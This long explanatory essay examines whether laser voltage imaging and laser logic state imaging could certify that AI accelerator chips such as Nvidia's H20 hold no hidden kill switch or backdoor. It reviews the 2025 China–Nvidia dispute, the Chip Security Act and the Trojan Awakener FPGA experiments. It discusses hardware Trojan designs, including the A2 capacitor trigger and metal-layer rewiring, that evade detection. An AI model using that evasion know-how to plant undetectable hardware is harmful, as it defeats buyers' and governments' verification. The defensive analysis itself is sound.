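# Laser Voltage Imaging and the Search for Hidden Functions in AI Chips

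## What a chip verifier is asked to rule out

Laser voltage imaging shows which parts of a microchip are electrically active while the chip runs. A laser scans the silicon on the back of the chip, and faint changes in the reflected light show where transistors are switching at a chosen frequency. Engineers use it mostly to diagnose chip failures. A later variant, laser logic state imaging, also shows the state of circuits that are not switching, and researchers have used it to find inactive malicious circuits on programmable chips. It might therefore also work on AI accelerators, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. A government or buyer that suspected a hidden off-switch in an accelerator could then look for one, and perhaps certify that there is none.

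### The H20 dispute

Governments already have such suspicions. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US restrictions on exports to China. The regulator was concerned that someone could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely, as Tang reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). It demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over relevant materials.

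The public case for the allegation was weak. The regulator relied on unnamed American AI experts. According to the English version of the notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), they had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were already mature. That doesn't show that Nvidia had put them in the H20, and the regulator offered no evidence that it had, as The Star's *Nvidia denies back-door features in its H20 chips* (2025) also pointed out.

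Nvidia denied the charge the same day. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that its processors neither have such features nor should have them, because a hardwired off-switch would be a permanent flaw that hostile actors could exploit. The post contains an assurance and an argument about incentives, but nothing that an outsider could check against a chip.

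Under Chinese law a summons is a fairly mild step, and Geopolitechs stressed that it is neither a penalty nor a formal cybersecurity review. A review can do real damage. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, less than two months after it opened, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains. The regulator does not seem to have published any such finding about the H20. But by August 12, 2025 Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the chip, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In November 2026 Nvidia said that it no longer shipped any licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20, to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips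 to China* (2026) put its sales of such products there at $2.4 billion in the preceding quarter, and noted that the company gave no reason for stopping. The dispute has shifted to trade policy, and nobody has publicly answered the technical question of whether the H20 contains hidden functions.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chinese regulator had also pointed to US lawmakers, who wanted tracking features on exported chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect the smuggling of advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* gives the vote as 42–0. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill,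 which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The text of the defence bill, which a senior House Republican released on December 8, included chip-tracking requirements, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The Act was not yet law on December 9, but Congress was on course to pass the package within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

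A version that Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, meaning a reliable way to verify whether a chip has been diverted to a forbidden destination. On-site audits would count, as would periodic attestations by a trustworthy American company that keeps control of the hardware, so the mechanism need not be in the chip. The most technical option is ping-based location verification, in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server and their travel time limits how far away the chip can be.

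The same amendment has a clause on kill switches that people on both sides have read too much into. It provides that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, presents this as an explicit ban on backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the clause leaves a manufacturer free to build a kill switch. The bill's history also gives a foreign buyer some grounds for unease. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which is critical of the bill, recounts that an early version would have ordered a study of mechanisms that modify a chip's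 function, by degrading performance or through a kill switch. The clause was already in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, two weeks before the summons.

Foster, who trained as a physicist, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the tracking measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported his account and noted that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account, if accurate, is evidence of what Nvidia could build, but not of what is in an H20.

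### Prover, verifier and the burden of proving absence

The prover is the party whose chips are examined, and the verifier is the party the examination must convince. In the H20 dispute, Nvidia is the prover and the Chinese regulator is the verifier. The roles would be reversed if Washington wanted assurance about a Chinese accelerator. If two governments agreed to inspect each other's data centres, the prover might be an operator that bought its chips and knows little more about their insides than the verifier does.

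Nvidia designs its processors using software and ready-made circuit blocks from many suppliers, and other companies manufacture them. Someone in that supply chain could in principle add a circuit without Nvidia's knowledge, in which case its denial would be sincere but wrong. China's regulator can obtain as many H20s as it likes and open them up, but it lacks a description of what should be inside, and it distrusts Nvidia, the company best placed to supply one.

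Proving that a chip has no kill switch is harder than proving that it has one. A verifier can prove that a kill switch exists by identifying the circuit and showing that a specific condition triggers it and stops the chip. Ruling one out requires a claim about every circuit in the chip and every condition under which it might run. A search that finds nothing supports that claim only to the extent that it would have found a kill switch if one were there.

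That last point has a simple form. Let *p* be the verifier's probability, before looking, that the chip hides a Trojan, and *d* the probability that the inspection would detect it if it were there. Suppose for simplicity that the inspection never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the chip still hides one is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

A verifier who starts with a 10% suspicion that a chip contains a Trojan, and trusts the inspection to catch nine Trojans in ten, should lower that to about 1.1% after a clean result. If the inspection would catch only half, the figure is 5.3%, which is weak assurance. The detection rate *d* depends on the kind of Trojan as well as the instrument, and an adversary who knows how the inspection works will choose a kind that it tends to miss. A rate measured on Trojans that researchers built for an experiment may therefore be too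 high, perhaps by a lot.

### What there is to inspect

A chip begins as a wafer of silicon. The manufacturer forms transistors, which are tiny electrically controlled switches, in a thin layer at one face of the wafer, then builds layers of metal wiring on top to connect them. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into dies, each carrying one complete circuit. A die goes into a package, which protects it, supplies it with power and connects it to the circuit board. In an AI accelerator, the same package usually holds stacks of memory as well. Large processors generally sit face down in the package, with the wiring towards the board and the bare silicon of the backside towards the cooler. This orientation makes laser imaging easier, because infrared light passes through silicon but not through metal wiring.

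Nvidia says the H100, a close relative of the H20, has about 80 billion transistors. Their arrangement is fixed at manufacture, which makes the accelerator an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC). The owner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), by contrast, sets its logic after manufacture by loading a configuration.

An accelerator's behaviour depends only partly on its transistors. Small controllers inside the chip start it up, manage its power and temperature, and check the software it loads. These controllers run firmware, low-level software that the vendor can usually replace after the sale. New firmware can change what the chip does while its transistors stay the same.

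### Trojans, backdoors and kill switches

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, undisclosed change to a circuit that adds or alters a function. The definition excludes design errors, even dangerous ones. Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws that Nvidia cites in its blog post, let attackers read data they should not have seen, but nobody planted them. The definition also excludes documented features, as well as malicious firmware, which does not change the circuit.

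Most of the Trojans that matter here have a trigger, which detects some condition, and a payload, which acts once the condition occurs. In a warning posted ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security described an example in which a manufacturer sends a device a specific signal, and the device turns on its microphone or collects data and sends it back. Until the signal arrives, the Trojan is dormant, meaning present in the chip but inactive. A Trojan without a trigger is always active, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of detecting it.

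"Backdoor" and "kill switch" describe what a function is for, whatever its physical form. A backdoor is an undisclosed way to gain access to or control over a chip. A kill switch disables a chip or degrades its performance, either on command or when some condition is met. Backdoors, kill switches and Trojans overlap only partly. For example, a backdoor can be implemented entirely in firmware, without a Trojan. A Trojan that occasionally corrupts a calculation could ruin a training run, but it is not a backdoor or, by most definitions, a kill switch.

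Nvidia's statement to the Associated Press denied remote access and control. That statement would still be true of a chip with a circuit that shut it down after a set number of operating hours, since such a circuit would need no remote party. Nvidia's later blog post covers this case because it denies kill switches of any kind. A certificate would need to be at least as broad as the blog post and to name the functions it rules out.

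### Hard cases

Manufacturers turn off parts of some chips so that they can use dies with a defect or two and make several products from one design. The full design of Nvidia's H100 die has 144 copies of its main processing unit, and the version sold for large servers has 132 of them enabled. The other 12 are inactive, but they differ from a dormant Trojan because no condition is supposed to activate them, and Nvidia has published the numbers. An inspector looking for inactive circuitry would find a great deal in these disabled units, all of it already explained.

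Debug ports are harder to classify. Every complex chip has connections through which engineers can halt it, read its internal state and test its parts, and manufacturers normally lock them before sale. Whoever holds the key has the kind of access that the word "backdoor" describes. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported that an undocumented key opened protected functions of an FPGA sold for military use, through its test port. They called it a backdoor, while the manufacturer, Microsemi, called it a facility for factory testing. Both sides more or less agreed that something was there, and examining the silicon more closely would not have settled whether it was a backdoor.

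Intel has sold server processors with built-in accelerators that the customer can activate later by buying a licence. This is structurally similar to a Trojan, in that a working circuit stays inactive until a particular digital message arrives, but the customer knows about it and presumably wants it. Even ordinary heat protection meets part of the definition of a kill switch, because it degrades the processor's performance under a particular condition, overheating. People accept this because the manual describes it and its purpose is clear.

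James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a kill switch made of thousands of small security blocks spread through an accelerator. The blocks each check a cryptographically signed licence and stop the chip from working normally without a valid one. The large number of blocks is meant to make them harder to disable for an attacker who has the chip in hand. A chip built to this design and sold with full documentation would contain a kill switch but no Trojan or backdoor. If a manufacturer put the same blocks in the same places and told nobody, the chip would contain a hardware Trojan. The two chips would have identical transistors, so images of those transistors would also be identical.

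Whether a function is hidden therefore depends on what the circuit does, what the maker disclosed, and to whom. A maker could tell its own government about an off-switch but not the foreign customer asking for a certificate, and the function would then be hidden from that customer. Vague disclosure can also leave a function hidden. For example, a data sheet may state that a chip has a management controller but omit one of the commands the controller accepts.

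The two sides of the American debate largely agree on what counts as a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defines it as hidden, undocumented access, which excludes location software that is transparent and under the owner's control. Nvidia likewise separates optional software that the user controls from a switch wired into the chip. The two sides disagree about control. If a supplier makes tracking software a condition of sale, as Nvidia is now doing with its own location software for some cloud companies outside the United States, the function is disclosed, but the owner cannot refuse it. Chip imaging has no bearing on whether the owner consents, so a certificate based on it should not address that question.

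A verifier can certify something narrower, that the chip contains no functions beyond those on a list declared by the prover. The verifier therefore needs the list before imaging the chip. The list also means the verifier doesn't have to judge intent, which can't be seen in silicon. An unexplained circuit counts as a finding whether it came from sabotage or carelessness, and the prover has to explain it.

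### Why testing the chip is not enough

The obvious way to look for an unwanted function is to feed the chip inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Manufacturers test every processor in a similar way before selling it. These tests work well against defects because nobody placed the defects to avoid detection, but someone who hides a function in a chip can choose a trigger that the tests are likely to miss.

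Suppose the trigger is one particular 128-bit value somewhere in the data that the chip processes. There are 2¹²⁸ such values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A million testers, each trying a trillion values per second, would need about ten trillion years to try them all, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. 128-bit encryption keys are safe from guessing for the same reason.

The example understates the tester's difficulty because it assumes that the trigger is a single value and that the tester knows its length and where to present it. A real trigger could be a sequence of events over several days, a date, or a combination of temperature and workload. The tester would also have to notice the payload when it fired, and might mistake a slow data leak or a performance loss of a few percent for noise. Functional testing can still rule out many Trojans, including those that are always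 active and those whose triggers occur in ordinary use, but it cannot show that no trigger exists.

Physical inspection is attractive because it avoids this arithmetic. The value that sets off the trigger may be one among 10³⁸, but the circuit that recognises it is always present in the silicon, so an inspector who can see circuits does not need to guess the value. Instead of trying all possible inputs, the inspector searches the transistors on the die, and a machine can work through the 80 billion on an H100. A circuit that compares incoming data with a stored 128-bit value might take a thousand transistors or so, about one part in 80 million of the chip.

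### Five conditions for a certificate

Using images instead of tests also means relying on different assumptions. A clean set of images justifies certifying that a fleet of accelerators contains no undeclared backdoor or kill switch only if five conditions all hold. If any one fails, the certificate may be worthless even if the images are accurate.

1. The function leaves a visible trace. A dormant circuit has to differ, in something the laser can register, from the same area of the chip without it. An added block of logic that holds a state is a promising target. A subtle change to transistors that were going to be there anyway is a much worse one.

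2. The instrument can reach the circuit and resolve it. Light has to get to the transistors through whatever the manufacturer has put on the back of the die, and the image has to be sharp enough to tell one small group of transistors from its neighbours. Success on an older programmable chip does not guarantee this on a new accelerator, whose transistors are far smaller.

3. There is a trusted reference. An image of 80 billion transistors means little by itself, as the H100's disabled units show. The verifier has to compare it with something, either a chip that is known to be clean or a set of design files, and has to have grounds for trusting that reference which do not come down to the prover's word.

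4. The silicon settles the behaviour. If firmware decides whether a chip will obey a shutdown command, two chips with identical circuits can behave differently, and one chip can behave differently next month. The campaigners for the Chip Security Act count it as a virtue of ping-based location checks that a software update could add them to existing chips. For a verifier with a microscope the same fact is a problem, since a function that arrives by update was not in the picture.

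5. The examined chips speak for the rest. Nobody will image every processor in a large data centre, so the verifier has to reason from a sample to the fleet, and a prover with something to hide has every reason to influence which chips end up in the sample.

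## How laser voltage imaging reads logic states

A dormant circuit can appear in a laser image only if it changes the light reflected from the chip. Mobile electric charge inside the transistors causes this change, and most of the technique's strengths and limitations follow from its dependence on that charge.

### Light through the back of the chip

Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared light with wavelengths above about 1.1 micrometres (µm). It absorbs light with shorter wavelengths because those photons have enough energy to free electrons in the silicon, while photons with longer wavelengths have too little and pass through. For the same reason, *Modulation to the Rescue* (Saß, Seifert and colleagues, 2023) gives 1.1 µm as the wavelength above which a probing laser does not affect the circuit's electrical behaviour.

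The laser beam enters through the back of the chip, crosses the silicon, reaches the transistors and reflects off the metal just beyond them. Switching a transistor on fills its narrow conducting channel with mobile charges, called free carriers, and switching it off clears most of them out. According to Semitracks' *Electro Optical Probing*, Heinrich and colleagues showed that free carriers change how much light silicon absorbs and its refractive index, a measure of how much it slows light. The reflected light therefore depends slightly on the voltages inside the transistor. For years engineers interpreted these signals by experience. In *Quantitative Investigation of Laser Beam Modulation in Electrically Active Devices* (2007), Kindereit, Woods and colleagues measured working transistors and their component parts and built a physical model of where the signal comes from.

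The signal is very weak. In an example from a Sandia National Laboratories slide deck, *Visible Light Laser Voltage Probing Advantages and Drawbacks to Near Infrared Probing* (Beutler, 2021), 3 milliwatts of laser light went in and 156 microwatts came back. The part of the returned light that carries information about the circuit is typically between a picowatt (a millionth of a microwatt) and a nanowatt.

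A frequency filter makes such a signal usable. If a transistor switches on and off a million times a second, the light reflected from it flickers at one megahertz (MHz). Noise is spread over a wide range of frequencies, so a filter that passes only a narrow band around 1 MHz removes nearly all the noise and keeps the flicker. A narrower band removes more noise, but the laser then has to stay longer at each point. *Trojan Awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2021), the main study of Trojan detection with this equipment, used bands 100 to 300 hertz wide at about 80,000 hertz and kept the beam on each point for two to five thousandths of a second.

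### Probing a point and mapping an area

In laser voltage probing (LVP), the engineer holds the beam on one spot and records how the reflected light varies over time, producing a waveform, or graph of the electrical signal there. A single recording is too noisy to read, so the chip has to repeat the same operation many times while the instrument averages the results. LVP is useful for examining a particular transistor that someone already suspects, but impractical for searching billions of them.

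Laser voltage imaging (LVI) scans the beam over an area and applies the filter at every point, producing a two-dimensional map in which everything that switches at the chosen frequency is bright. Beutler shows one patch of circuitry mapped at 50 MHz and again at 25 MHz. The 50 MHz map shows the circuits that distribute the clock, the regular pulse that keeps a chip's operations in step. Data that alternate between 0 and 1 at every pulse need two pulses to complete a cycle, so the circuits that carry them appear at 25 MHz.

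Engineers from the toolmaker DCG Systems and from Nvidia presented LVI as an emerging failure-analysis technique in a November 2010 talk (Skvortsov, Ng and colleagues, *Laser Voltage Imaging*). Nvidia, the prover in the H20 dispute, has therefore known the method since its early days. When the light source is incoherent rather than a true laser, engineers call the same two techniques electro-optical probing and electro-optical frequency mapping. The *Trojan Awakener* experiments used an incoherent source, though the paper uses the word "laser".

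LVI can miss circuits, which is a serious limitation for a verifier. A circuit that is not switching does not make the light flicker, so it does not appear on the map at any frequency. A circuit that switches irregularly may also be hard to see, because its signal is spread over many frequencies and little of it gets through the filter.

Plain LVI can find some dormant Trojans because the clock may still reach their flip-flops, memory elements that store bits and update when the clock pulses. In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels and colleagues describe an earlier detection method that used plain LVI to locate every flip-flop in a design. It could not find changes in combinational logic, the gates that have no memory and respond only to their current inputs. A trigger that compares incoming data with a fixed value can consist entirely of such gates. LVI can also miss a dormant payload's flip-flops,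 because designers save energy by cutting off the clock to flip-flops that are not in use. A certificate that covers dormant functions in general therefore has to be based on laser logic state imaging (LLSI).

### Making a still circuit visible

LLSI can image transistors that are not switching. The operator stops the clock, so that every transistor holds its state, and adds a small ripple to the supply voltage. In the *Trojan Awakener* experiments, the ripple was 150 to 200 millivolts from peak to trough, on a supply of about one volt. When a transistor is on, the charge in its channel rises and falls with the ripple. A transistor that is off has few charges in its channel, so it responds much more weakly. The operator then makes an ordinary LVI scan with the filter set to the ripple's frequency, and the transistors that are on appear bright.

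*Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) explains how laser voltage imaging reveals stored data. The simplest logic gate, an inverter, has one transistor on the supply side and one on the ground side. Its input turns one on and the other off, so the position of the bright spot in the image shows the input. A basic memory cell consists of two inverters that feed each other. When the cell stores a 1, the two transistors on one diagonal are on, and when it stores a 0, the two on the other diagonal are on.

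LLSI is promising for detecting dormant Trojans for the same reason. Standard logic gates have at least one transistor on whatever their inputs, so a Trojan made of them adds bright spots to the image even if its trigger condition has never occurred, as long as it has power and the ripple reaches it.

Large chips do not always meet those two conditions. They often have several supply lines, and Saß and colleagues counted twelve on the Intel chipset they examined. A ripple on one line shows only the circuits attached to it, so the verifier has to know about all the lines and vary each one. Chips also cut power to idle blocks. A circuit in an unpowered block would stay dark in the image, so the verifier would have to get the block switched on first.

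The clock has to stay stopped for the whole scan. In the 2020 experiments, Krachenfels and colleagues needed about 65 seconds to scan a block of 16 registers, the small stores that hold a chip's working data. Keeping the clock stopped was easy on an FPGA running the researchers' own design. On a commercial accelerator, a verifier would probably need the manufacturer's help to hold the whole chip at a chosen clock cycle.

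LLSI came from chip manufacturing, where it was intended for process development and debugging. Niu, Khoo and colleagues introduced it in an Intel paper, *Laser Logic State Imaging (LLSI)*, at a failure-analysis conference on November 10, 2014. Engineers could already read static logic states from the faint infrared light that transistors emit by themselves, but those images were blurry, and the light was hard to detect in chips with low supply voltages and little leakage current. The paper's conference summary reports that LLSI improved resolution by 50% and extended the method to supplies of half a volt or less. Security researchers adopted LLSI later, and in their 2020 paper Krachenfels and colleagues disclaim credit for both the technique and the equipment.

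### How fine a detail the laser can resolve

Light cannot be focused to a perfect point. The usual measure of the resulting blur is the Rayleigh criterion, which Tan, Karri and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security*, apply to optical probing:

*d* = 0.61 × *λ* / NA

Here *d* is the smallest distance at which two points look separate, and *λ* is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. If there is an air gap between the lens and the chip, NA cannot exceed 1. A solid immersion lens, a small dome of silicon pressed against the back of the die, raises NA to about 3 because light no longer crosses from silicon into air.

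Three published setups show the range:

| Setup | Wavelength | NA | Smallest resolvable distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, air-gap lens | 1.3 µm | 0.71 | about 1.1 µm |
| Infrared, solid immersion lens | 1,319 nm | 3.3 | about 244 nm |
| Shorter wavelength, solid immersion lens | 785 nm | 3.0 | about 160 nm |

The air-gap setup comes from *Trojan Awakener*, and the other two are Beutler's. *Visible Light LVP on Ultra-Thinned Substrates*, by Beutler, Clement and colleagues, lists 272 nm for a wavelength of 1,340 nm and an NA of 3.0, which matches the formula's result.

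Resolution figures from different authors are not always comparable. *Optical Analysis of Integrated Circuits*, a University of Florida lecture by Rahman and Asadi, uses a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.61, which makes the same microscope look 18% sharper. It also gives the diameter of the laser spot as 1.22 × *λ* / NA, twice the Rayleigh distance. A figure such as "200 nm resolution" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and wavelength used to calculate it.

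Better lenses will not improve resolution much further. The NA of a silicon lens cannot exceed the refractive index of silicon, about 3.5, and at that limit the 1,319 nm laser would still resolve only 230 nm. The remaining option is a shorter wavelength, which brings back the problem of absorption. Light at 785 nm frees electrons in the silicon, and Beutler reports that the extra charge distorts the waveforms of the circuits under the beam. Even at 1,064 nm, just below the threshold, *Continuous Wave 1064nm Laser for Laser Voltage Imaging and Probing Applications* (2014) reports that the better resolution comes "at a cost of increased intrusion". The silicon must also be very thin for these shorter wavelengths to get through.

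The sharpest setup in the table, Beutler's at 785 nm, has another limitation for this purpose because its images are LVI images of circuits that were switching. *Trojan Awakener* did image static circuits, using LLSI, but with the setup at the top of the table, whose resolution is about seven times coarser. Neither experiment demonstrated 160 nm resolution on dormant circuits.

### Beams wider than a transistor

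A laser spot about 1 µm wide covers many transistors on a modern chip, yet the image can still contain information about each one. The scanner moves in steps of a few nanometres, so the beam covers each transistor many times, each time with a slightly different set of neighbours. The beam is brightest in the middle, so a transistor contributes most to the signal when the beam is centred on it.

Suppose two transistors are 0.3 µm apart, each gives a signal of 1 when it is on and the beam is centred on it, and their signals add. The beam has a bell-shaped profile 1 µm wide at half its peak brightness, so when it is centred on one transistor, it also picks up about 78% of the signal from the other. As the beam moves from the left transistor to the right one, the reading falls from 1 to 0.78 if only the left one is on, and rises from 0.78 to 1 if only the right one is on. If both are on, the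 reading is 1.78 over each transistor. The transistors never appear as separate spots, but each of the three cases gives different readings.

This gets harder as transistors get closer together. At a distance of 0.1 µm, the 78% becomes 97%, so the instrument has to detect a 3% difference against the noise. With dozens of transistors under the beam, many combinations of on and off would give nearly identical readings.

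Beutler defines crosstalk as a laser spot so large that it overlaps two nodes of combinational logic, so that the signal from one contaminates the reading of the other. In his example, a chip made on a 14 nm process showed crosstalk when viewed with the 1,319 nm laser and the best available lens, and switching to 785 nm removed nearly all of it. Blur can also create features that don't correspond to any single transistor. In *Understanding spatial resolution of laser voltage imaging*, Ravikumar, Lim and colleagues (2018) modelled LVI images from the shape of the beam and the layout of the circuit beneath it, and used the model to attribute some abnormal signals to poor resolution.

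Researchers disagree about how much the limited resolution matters. Tan and colleagues point out that on chips made with the most advanced processes, each bright spot is often a cluster of many gates, which they call "very hard or impossible" to interpret. Krachenfels and colleagues reply in effect that LLSI does not need to isolate single transistors, as long as different logic states produce different patterns. In their 2020 experiments, a register occupied about 7 by 9 µm, which was large enough to produce a recognisable pattern despite a 1 µm blur. They also cite Intel's original work, which applied LLSI to single inverters on a 14 nm test chip.

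I think the two sides are mostly talking about different tasks, and the distinction matters for certification. -->

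## What the Trojan-detection experiments have shown

An image too blurry for stealing a key from a chip can still be good enough for finding a Trojan. Stealing the key requires reading every bit correctly, but finding a Trojan only requires noticing that a patch of the chip looks different from how it should, without knowing what each transistor is doing. *Trojan Awakener* seems to be the only published study in which researchers used LLSI to look for dormant Trojans on real chips.

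### Three chips and two snapshots

The study assumes a company that builds a product around an FPGA and trusts its own design house, but worries that someone might later replace the whole chip or load a different configuration on the way to the customer. The natural check is to compare configuration files, but in some defence and aerospace products the configuration is stored inside the chip and the tester in the field cannot read it out.

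Krachenfels and colleagues compare LLSI images of a clean chip with those of a suspect chip. The design house images the clean chip first. The tester later images the suspect chip with the clock stopped at the same cycle, and subtracts one set of images from the other. Unchanged areas appear as an even grey, and changes appear as black and white spots.

Much of an FPGA consists of repeated tiles, each containing flip-flops and lookup tables. A lookup table is a small memory that stores an output for every combination of inputs, so it can implement any small piece of logic. Electronic switches called multiplexers connect everything. The configuration is the set of stored bits that fills the tables and sets the switches, and a Trojan on an FPGA is a change to those bits.

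The researchers used two chips from Xilinx, now part of AMD: a Kintex-7 made on a 28 nm process and an UltraScale made on a 20 nm process. Both keep their configuration in memory that empties when the power goes off. The third chip, Microchip's 28 nm PolarFire SoC, keeps its configuration in flash cells, which hold their contents without power. They tried the following changes:

| Change | Kintex-7 | UltraScale | PolarFire SoC |
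|---|---|---|---|
| Unused lookup table put to use | visible | visible | visible |
| Different inputs to a lookup table | visible | visible | visible |
| Smallest reported change to a table's contents | one bit, visible | one bit, visible | two bits, visible |
| Flip-flop holding 1 instead of 0 | visible | visible | visible |
| Signal sent by a different route | visible | not reported | not reported |
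| Two benchmark Trojans | both visible | not reported | not reported |
| Two images of the same clean design | no clear difference | not reported | not reported |

The one-bit result is the most impressive, because a six-input lookup table stores 64 bits and changing one is the smallest possible change to its contents. Surprisingly, the number of changed bits did not predict the size of the difference in the image. The researchers suspect that most of the signal comes from the multiplexers that select a stored bit, and little from the memory cells.

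A textbook lookup table shows why that would matter. Its multiplexers form a tree. The first input narrows 64 candidate bits to 32, the second narrows them to 16, and so on until one is left. A changed bit alters voltages further down the tree only as far as the current inputs let it through, so the visibility of the change can depend on those inputs. On the PolarFire, changes to a table's contents showed up more strongly when all its inputs were 0 than when they were all 1. A verifier would probably want snapshots of the chip in several states, but the study did not measure how many would be enough.

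The 20 nm chip gave a smaller and blurrier difference than the 28 nm Kintex-7. Krachenfels and colleagues suggest that a weaker supply ripple on the 20 nm chip's circuit board caused the blur, and conclude that the manufacturing process had no significant effect. This result is reassuring only for chips one generation apart.

When a flip-flop changed value, many spots changed, presumably because nearby buffers and wiring switches changed too. The researchers specified two flip-flops on the Kintex-7 identically, but the two produced different patterns. They could only guess at the reason because they did not have the manufacturer's layout. Their images showed where something had changed, but were much less informative about what had changed.

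The routing test was a response to a Trojan that Maik Ender and colleagues published in 2017, which can work without added logic. The Trojan sends some signals by a longer path, so that a protection against key theft fails when the chip runs at a particular frequency. To imitate this, Krachenfels and colleagues moved a pass-through lookup table a few tiles away without changing where the signal started and ended. The detour was visible in the routing areas as well as at the table, but it crossed several tiles, so it's unclear how short a detour the method could detect.

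### Two Trojans and one control

The researchers took two complete Trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection of test cases. One adds six logic gates and no memory. The other adds gates and a 15-state counter built from flip-flops. A Trojan can use such a counter to wait until an event has happened a certain number of times. The researchers fixed the position and wiring of the rest of each design, so the Trojan accounted for nearly all of the change.

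Both Trojans showed up clearly without being triggered. For the six-gate Trojan, the differences are plain even in the published image, which covers only part of the design.

They also imaged the same area of the clean counter design in two separate runs and subtracted one image from the other. They needed this control because the microscope's focus drifted slightly during scans, and drift alone makes two images of an unchanged chip differ. The subtraction showed no clear differences. Krachenfels and colleagues say this proves that noise alone did not cause the differences they had attributed to the Trojan, which is a fair conclusion for the area they imaged on that chip.

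The study is convincing as a proof of concept, but it doesn't give the detection rate needed for a certificate. Two detections in two attempts are too few to estimate that rate well. A method that caught only 22% of such Trojans would still have a 5% chance of catching both. At that rate, a clean result would reduce a verifier's suspicion from 10% to only 7.9%. The true rate is probably much higher for Trojans like these two, but nobody has measured it.

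The researchers also did not run a blind test. They knew which image contained the Trojan and roughly where to look, and they judged the differences by eye. In a real inspection, the examiner would not know whether the chip contained a Trojan and would need a predetermined rule for how large a difference counts as evidence of one.

False alarms could be just as troublesome. Suppose a large die requires 10,000 images, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing a spurious difference. A clean chip would then produce about ten suspicious spots. Rescanning them would eliminate those caused by drift, but not those caused by small manufacturing differences between the reference chip and the chip being tested. The paper describes one board of each type, so its clean and altered images presumably came from the same chip and could not have shown such differences.

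### Why an FPGA is a favourable case

The researchers could image the same silicon twice only because the chips were FPGAs. They could load a clean design and image it, then load the altered design and image it again, with every transistor in the same place. Nobody can remove a Trojan from a finished ASIC to image the same chip without it. The researchers could also stop both versions at the same clock cycle.

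Small circuit changes also look bigger on an FPGA than on an ASIC. An added gate on an FPGA takes up a lookup table, with all its multiplexers, and the switches that carry signals to and from it. The simplest gate on an ASIC is two transistors. Six gates are therefore a much larger target on the Kintex-7 than they would be on an AI accelerator.

The routing result depends even more on the type of chip. An FPGA routes signals through transistors, so changing a route changes the state of those transistors, which the laser can detect. On an ASIC, most of the route is metal. Someone could move a wire without changing any transistor, so the Kintex-7 result gives little reason to expect LLSI to detect the change.

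Trojans may in one respect be easier to detect in an ASIC than in an FPGA. In *Trojan-D2*, Parvin, Goli and colleagues (2023) object that FPGA tests are unrepresentative because the design software may arrange a circuit differently each time it runs. A clean version and an infected version could then differ almost everywhere for reasons unrelated to the Trojan. Someone who tampers with an ASIC at the factory would more likely put the Trojan in empty space and leave the existing circuit alone, so that only the Trojan stands out. Krachenfels and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the layout of everything except the Trojan, which was sensible but also made the differences they found easier to interpret.

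### From changed configurations to changed silicon

The abstract of *Trojan Awakener* describes the technique as "capable of detecting virtually all classes of dormant Trojans", and Krachenfels and colleagues kept the phrase in the 2023 journal version. They measured changes to logic, stored values and routing on FPGAs. They had no chips with Trojans built into the silicon during manufacture, so the paper gives reasons to expect success on those but no measurements.

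For ASICs, Krachenfels and colleagues propose finding the position of every transistor and laying the design file over the image. Any mismatch would be suspicious, and the verifier would not need a golden chip, meaning a physical chip known to be clean. They concede that this would miss changes confined to the metal layers if those changes do not affect the reflected light. A rewired gate might still be detected, but only if the new connection put its transistors into a different state at the moment of the snapshot.

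That is a serious exception to "virtually all". A manufacturer could change the function of existing gates just by connecting them differently, and the transistor layout would still look correct.

Two other kinds of Trojan are hard to detect with most methods, but the researchers are more optimistic about finding these. The first is A2, which Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues described in 2016. Its trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Each time a chosen event occurs, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and when enough has built up, the payload activates. The circuit is tiny and uses almost no power.

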